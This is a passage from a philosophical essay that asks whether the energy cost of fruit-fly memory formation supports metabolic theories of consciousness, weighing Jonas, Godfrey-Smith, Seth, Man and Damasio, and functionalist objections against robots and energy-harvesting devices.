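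Evan Thompson, in his book *Mind in Life*, combined this idea with autopoiesis, the biological term for "self-production". A cell, for example, makes its own membrane and machinery. For Thompson, sugar counts as food for a bacterium only because of how the bacterium's metabolism works, so a living thing gives its surroundings a meaning they would not otherwise have. Whether it also feels anything is a separate question, which Thompson discusses in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022). There he examines biopsychism, the view that all organisms can feel. He sets aside the stronger claim that only organisms can, since judging it would require judging whether robots can feel too.

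Godfrey-Smith (2016) argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that a bacterium is a subject only in a minimal sense. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier, swims straight if conditions are improving and turns at random if they are getting worse. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it does not maintain a metabolism or control its own boundary, so he thinks the bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than the camera does. He thinks experience also requires the more complex sensing and action that animals evolved.

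Seth, a neuroscientist, defends biological naturalism, the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In his account, the brain constantly predicts the body's condition in order to control it, and emotions feel good or bad because they are part of that control. Gardels (2026) introduced Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* under the title *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, which is firmer than Seth's own conclusion. Seth says that his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether.

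Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, suggest that a machine might acquire an equivalent of feeling without being alive. Homeostasis is the regulation of the body's internal states within limits that allow it to survive, and they treat feelings as the mental expression of those states. A machine that had to regulate itself in a similar way might therefore come to have something equivalent. Science News, in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, quotes their explanation that today's robots have no feelings because nobody designed them to represent their internal states in a form they could experience.

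A separate argument, based on energy rather than life, challenges substrate independence, the idea that the same mental process can run on any suitable material. It reasons that real information processing needs energy, and how a system gets and uses energy depends on its materials, so information processing depends on materials too. The argument is weak because it uses "depends" too loosely. Materials clearly affect how fast and efficiently a system works, but an inefficient system may still carry out the same process.

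None of these arguments rests on what an animal loses by forming a memory. Jonas died in 1993, twelve years before Mery and Kawecki published their survival test. Godfrey-Smith discusses synaptic plasticity, but only to argue that living systems change merely by being used. Seth mentions the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, but applies it to the brain's predictions. The argument about materials comes closest, since its supporters compare how efficiently brains and computers learn, but they do not ask whether learning leaves an animal with less energy to live on. The next two arguments are therefore reconstructions that combine the philosophers' claims about living things with the fly results.

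### An argument from what the animal has to lose

The first reconstruction applies Jonas's reasoning to memory:

1. A fly forms a long-term memory (LTM) by using something it needs to stay alive.
2. When that is scarce, storing a lesson can kill the fly, and so can failing to store one.
3. What a fly stores therefore depends on what it needs as well as on what has happened to it.
4. A computer on mains power can store anything without harming itself, so what it stores reflects only what its owner wants.

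If all this is right, a lesson matters to the fly in a way that it cannot matter to the computer.

The first step is uncertain, because the flies that formed long-term memories may have died of thirst. But it hardly matters to the argument whether the fly loses energy, water or something else, as long as the loss makes it less likely to survive.

The third step has better support. Starving flies form long-term memories about nutritious food but not about shocks, as one would expect if a fly's needs affect what it stores.

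However, a starving fly still stores the shock as anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM). Hunger changes how long a memory of danger can last, but nobody has tested whether it also makes a fly selective about which dangers it stores in long-term memory. Jiang and colleagues' rule predicts that it should. With a reserve 70% full, a fly should store a lesson in long-term memory if the surprise is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1. Training moderately hungry flies with strong or weak shocks would test this. If the flies treated both alike, the claim that their memories reflect what matters to them would be much weaker.

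### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. They can point out that Jiang and colleagues' policy for choosing between LTM and ARM is a function that a computer can run. If the policy is what makes a lesson matter to an animal, then the lesson also matters to a program that runs the policy.

Seth answers arguments of this sort by saying that simulating something does not usually produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online critique, accepts this for weather but gives the functionalist response that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply.

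The simulated fly really makes a choice, because comparing the reserve and the surprise with a threshold is a calculation, and the program carries it out. But the program only represents the energy reserve, as a weather simulation only represents rain, and the computer keeps running when the number reaches zero. A defender of the argument therefore has to base it on the consequences of the choice, because a program can copy the choice itself exactly.

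But a robot with a real battery can face these consequences too, because it stops if it uses too much energy on learning. The argument from stakes separates an animal from a program on mains power much better than from a machine that can run out of energy.

The argument also doesn't depend on the energy used for learning. A fly that formed memories without using any energy would still need food, and a smell that predicted a shock would still signal danger to it. By Jonas's reasoning, the lesson would matter to this fly as much as to an ordinary one, because either could die. A well-fed laboratory fly replaces the energy it uses within hours and seems to lose little by remembering, yet nobody who accepts Jonas's view would say that its memories therefore matter less to it. The energy needed to form a memory is a clear sign that an animal depends on its surroundings, but the animal would depend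 on them even if memory required no energy.

According to the online essay *Questioning Computationalism*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that neurons have to work for their food and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. The essayist first found this baffling, since programs have simulated competition for decades, but later came to see some of what Dennett meant. Van Rossum and Pache's learning rules simulate such competition. The synapses in their networks compete to change, which makes learning more efficient, although no synapse is short of any resource.

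### A program with something to lose

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build a network whose mistakes could harm it. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A digit from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, which sets how much its weights change after each image, and a digit from 0 to 4 could lower it.

At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the program used the digit it had just recognised to decide whether to try a higher or lower rate. It tested the new rate and the current one on the most recent images, and switched only if the new rate gave more correct answers. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0, for instance, counted as a 9.

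With up to about ten swaps in each pass through the images, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the network that regulated its own rate. With 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

Man and colleagues attribute this advantage to the network's vulnerability. A simpler explanation is that it could change its learning rate when the labels changed, and the ordinary network could not. They did not compare it with standard methods that adjust learning rates automatically. In their published pseudocode, a mistake also does no direct harm. The rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, so the network always gets the rate it has just tested, even if the image showed a different digit. A better test would change the rate according to the digit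 actually shown, so that a wrong prediction could harm the network.

Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems because their designers simply programmed them to keep an arbitrary value, labelled "homeostatic", within a range. Their own network goes further, since the value it regulates, its learning rate, determines how well it learns. But learning does not use up the learning rate in the way that forming memories uses up a starving fly's energy, so the network never has to be selective about what it stores.

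### An argument from how flies consolidate memories

The second reconstruction starts from Plaçais and colleagues' finding that higher fuel use in mushroom body neurons can determine whether long-term memory forms. Fuel use would then be a step in storing the memory as well as a way to keep the neurons running. If so, an engineer who copied the process but treated metabolism only as a power supply would leave out part of it.

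Godfrey-Smith makes the philosophical half of the argument. He accepts that a robot learns in a broad sense, but two systems can both learn and still differ greatly in how they do it. Living neurons also change through use, exchange chemicals such as nitric oxide with blood vessels and glia, and keep themselves alive, and these processes affect one another. A computer does different things, rather than the same things in a different material. He therefore sees no reason to think that a conventional computer could have experience like ours. Seth adds that some neurons may fire partly to stop damaging by-products of metabolism from building up, so the same pulse may both send a signal and protect the cell.

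Godfrey-Smith uses this point against a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would stay the same, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would meanwhile fade away. Godfrey-Smith replies that the behaviour would change, because silicon parts could not do everything that neurons do.

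Suppose silicon parts replaced the neurons of a fly's mushroom bodies and copied their firing exactly, but ran on a battery. In real flies, higher fuel use in these neurons makes the fly eat more sugar, and the sugar helps to trigger consolidation. The altered fly would presumably not eat the extra sugar and would form a poorer memory, even though every part had fired correctly.

An engineer could fix this by adding a part that makes the fly eat whenever real neurons would have used more fuel. The fly would then behave normally even though the replacement neurons have no metabolism. So the example shows that a replacement must copy more than firing, as Godfrey-Smith says, but not that it must be alive. His case is stronger if each repair leaves another effect to copy. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's point that nitric oxide spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would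 have to detect it in an impractical number of places.

### How far the energy supply can be separated from memory

In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith's project fails largely because of "the nature and modularization of metabolism". If metabolism consists of fairly self-contained modules, a memory may need what one module supplies without depending on everything else involved in being alive.

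Some fly results fit this objection. Reducing a single enzyme made flies form long-term memories after fewer training sessions, and the memory that follows massed training can rely on either fatty acids or ketone bodies. These results suggest that memory formation does not depend on one particular chemistry, though they don't show that a memory can form with no metabolism at all.

The fly's response to sugar is an even bigger problem for the argument. When Francés and colleagues withheld food from flies after training, artificially activating the flies' fructose-sensing neurons restored their long-term memory without supplying any energy. A signal therefore permits the memory, and that signal can occur without the need or the meal it normally accompanies. A functionalist will say that a machine can copy a signal.

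A defender of metabolic theories can reply that the signal has its role only in a body that can starve. Fructose neurons normally respond to a meal, and flies that used such signals well presumably survived better. Activating the neurons in an unfed fly produces a false signal, and a signal can be false only if it has a function. A false signal can also be harmful, as it was for the starving flies that Plaçais and Preat forced to form LTM.

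This answer is reasonable, but it proves less than a metabolic theory needs. The solar device also depends on a signal, its reading of the charge in its capacitor, and that signal is useful only because the device can run out of energy. So the defender has shown that the signal must belong to something with a real energy reserve, a condition the device meets with its capacitor.

Seth argues more generally that a complete simulation of a human brain would have to include metabolism, because some neurons interact with it, according to the description of *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Alex O'Connor's podcast interview with him. Functionalists can accept this and simulate metabolism too. Seth's deeper objection is that the result would still be a simulation, which would be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness. The fly experiments add to what a simulation would have to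 include, but they don't help decide whether that simulation would be conscious.

### Whether experience needs lasting memory

Both reconstructions use findings about long-term memory, which experience probably does not require. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. For the rest of his life, Molaison formed almost no new lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation, enjoy a joke and do crossword puzzles, and nobody who met him doubted that he was conscious.

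Molaison got better with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. His brain could still change in lasting ways, so his case doesn't show what a person without any lasting plasticity would be like.

Timing gives a stronger reason. A fly takes hours to consolidate a long-term memory. If it feels a shock at all, it feels it long before consolidation ends, so the feeling cannot depend on what happens afterwards.

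If experience depended on forming long-term memories, a fly would stop experiencing danger when it began to starve and no longer formed them, although it still learns to avoid the smell. That would be an odd result for a theory that starts from bodily need. Godfrey-Smith thinks the oldest feelings may be thirst, the need for salt and the feeling of too little air, and hunger seems to belong with them. He develops the view that complex abilities such as sophisticated memory and attention transformed simpler feelings that already existed, in reply to the view that experience appeared late, together with those abilities. A metabolic theorist who agrees that simpler feelings came first has no reason to expect experience to need memory that takes a lot of energy to form.

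The objection does little to weaken the theories of Jonas, Godfrey-Smith or Seth, since none of them claims that storing memories produces experience. But it does reduce the support that the fly experiments give those theories, because the closest link between energy and function in these experiments is in a process that experience probably doesn't require.

Better evidence for metabolic theories of mind would concern perception. Padamsey and colleagues provide some, because they found that restricting food changed what mice could see. But the hormone leptin restored the precision of the mice's neurons, so a signal could substitute for the energy reserve itself, as with fructose in the fly.

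### Bacteria, plants and phones

Too many organisms hold back energy-intensive responses when resources are scarce for this to be a sign of experience. When amino acids run short, *E. coli* makes a signalling molecule that cuts the production of ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery. Many plants make defensive chemicals only after insects have started to eat them, and some weaken these defences in shade, where they get less light for photosynthesis.

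Supporters of metabolic theories disagree about how to respond. Biopsychists can accept the result, since they hold that bacteria and plants feel something. Godfrey-Smith does not dismiss biopsychism, but he prefers to say that such organisms are subjects without experience. When a bacterium adjusts its chemistry to its surroundings to stay alive, he calls this "proto-cognitive", a forerunner of thinking. Seth rejects the claim that all life is conscious and leaves open what separates conscious organisms from the rest. He suggests that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of information about the body and the world to guide their survival.

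For Godfrey-Smith and Seth, then, holding back a response that uses a lot of energy can at most help to show that something is a living subject. Even for that it is an unreliable sign, because the same rule is useful to anything with a limited energy supply, alive or not. A phone, for example, dims its screen when its battery is low. To distinguish the fly from the phone, a metabolic theorist has to return to the fact that the fly keeps rebuilding itself.

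### Whether an energy-harvesting learner would qualify

Lee and colleagues' solar device has a real energy reserve, unlike the simulated fly, and it postpones learning when that reserve is low. The main theories would still not count it as having a mind, for different reasons.

| Theory | What the device has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas and Thompson | A supply that it can exhaust | Any need to rebuild itself in order to exist |
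| Godfrey-Smith | Learning, in a broad sense | A metabolism, control of its own boundary, and the fine detail of living cells |
| Seth | Real limits on its energy | Self-production, and a brain-like system that controls a living body |
| Man and Damasio | An internal state that affects whether it can learn | An aim of preserving itself, and a way to feel its own condition |

Jonas gives the clearest reason. The device is the same object in the dark as in the light, whereas a fly that stops using energy is soon no longer a fly. Man and Damasio identify a different gap by asking "whose goals?" A programmer set the device's target of learning a certain number of examples, and nothing in its planning concerns its own survival.

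Man and Damasio's requirements would be the easiest for an engineer to meet. They require regulation that resembles homeostasis, and they look for bodies that could support it in soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. Seth accepts that a physical robot could have real homeostasis, because it has to maintain its energy and keep its structure intact. He denies that this would give it autopoiesis, because it would not produce its own parts.

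Commentaries on Seth's article question this distinction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the approach indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that convincing limits on what could be conscious are very unlikely. Seth already accepts part of this, since he does not think life must be based on carbon. A machine that rebuilt itself from materials it collected might count as alive by his standards, and he would then have no objection in principle to its being conscious.

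EcoBot-III, the robot that collected its own food, shows how such a machine might fall short. It got its power from living bacteria in its fuel cells, which maintained themselves. A fly also depends on descendants of bacteria for power, because its mitochondria evolved from them. But a fly's cells use that energy to replace their own worn-out parts, including much of the mitochondria themselves. EcoBot-III used the energy from its bacteria to move around and process its food, and an engineer had to replace its worn-out parts.

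If EcoBot-III had a planner like the solar device's, it would face nearly the same choice as a hungry fly, but Jonas, Godfrey-Smith and Seth would have no more reason to think it had a mind. A robot that rebuilt itself would come much closer to meeting their conditions, even if its memories took almost no energy to store.
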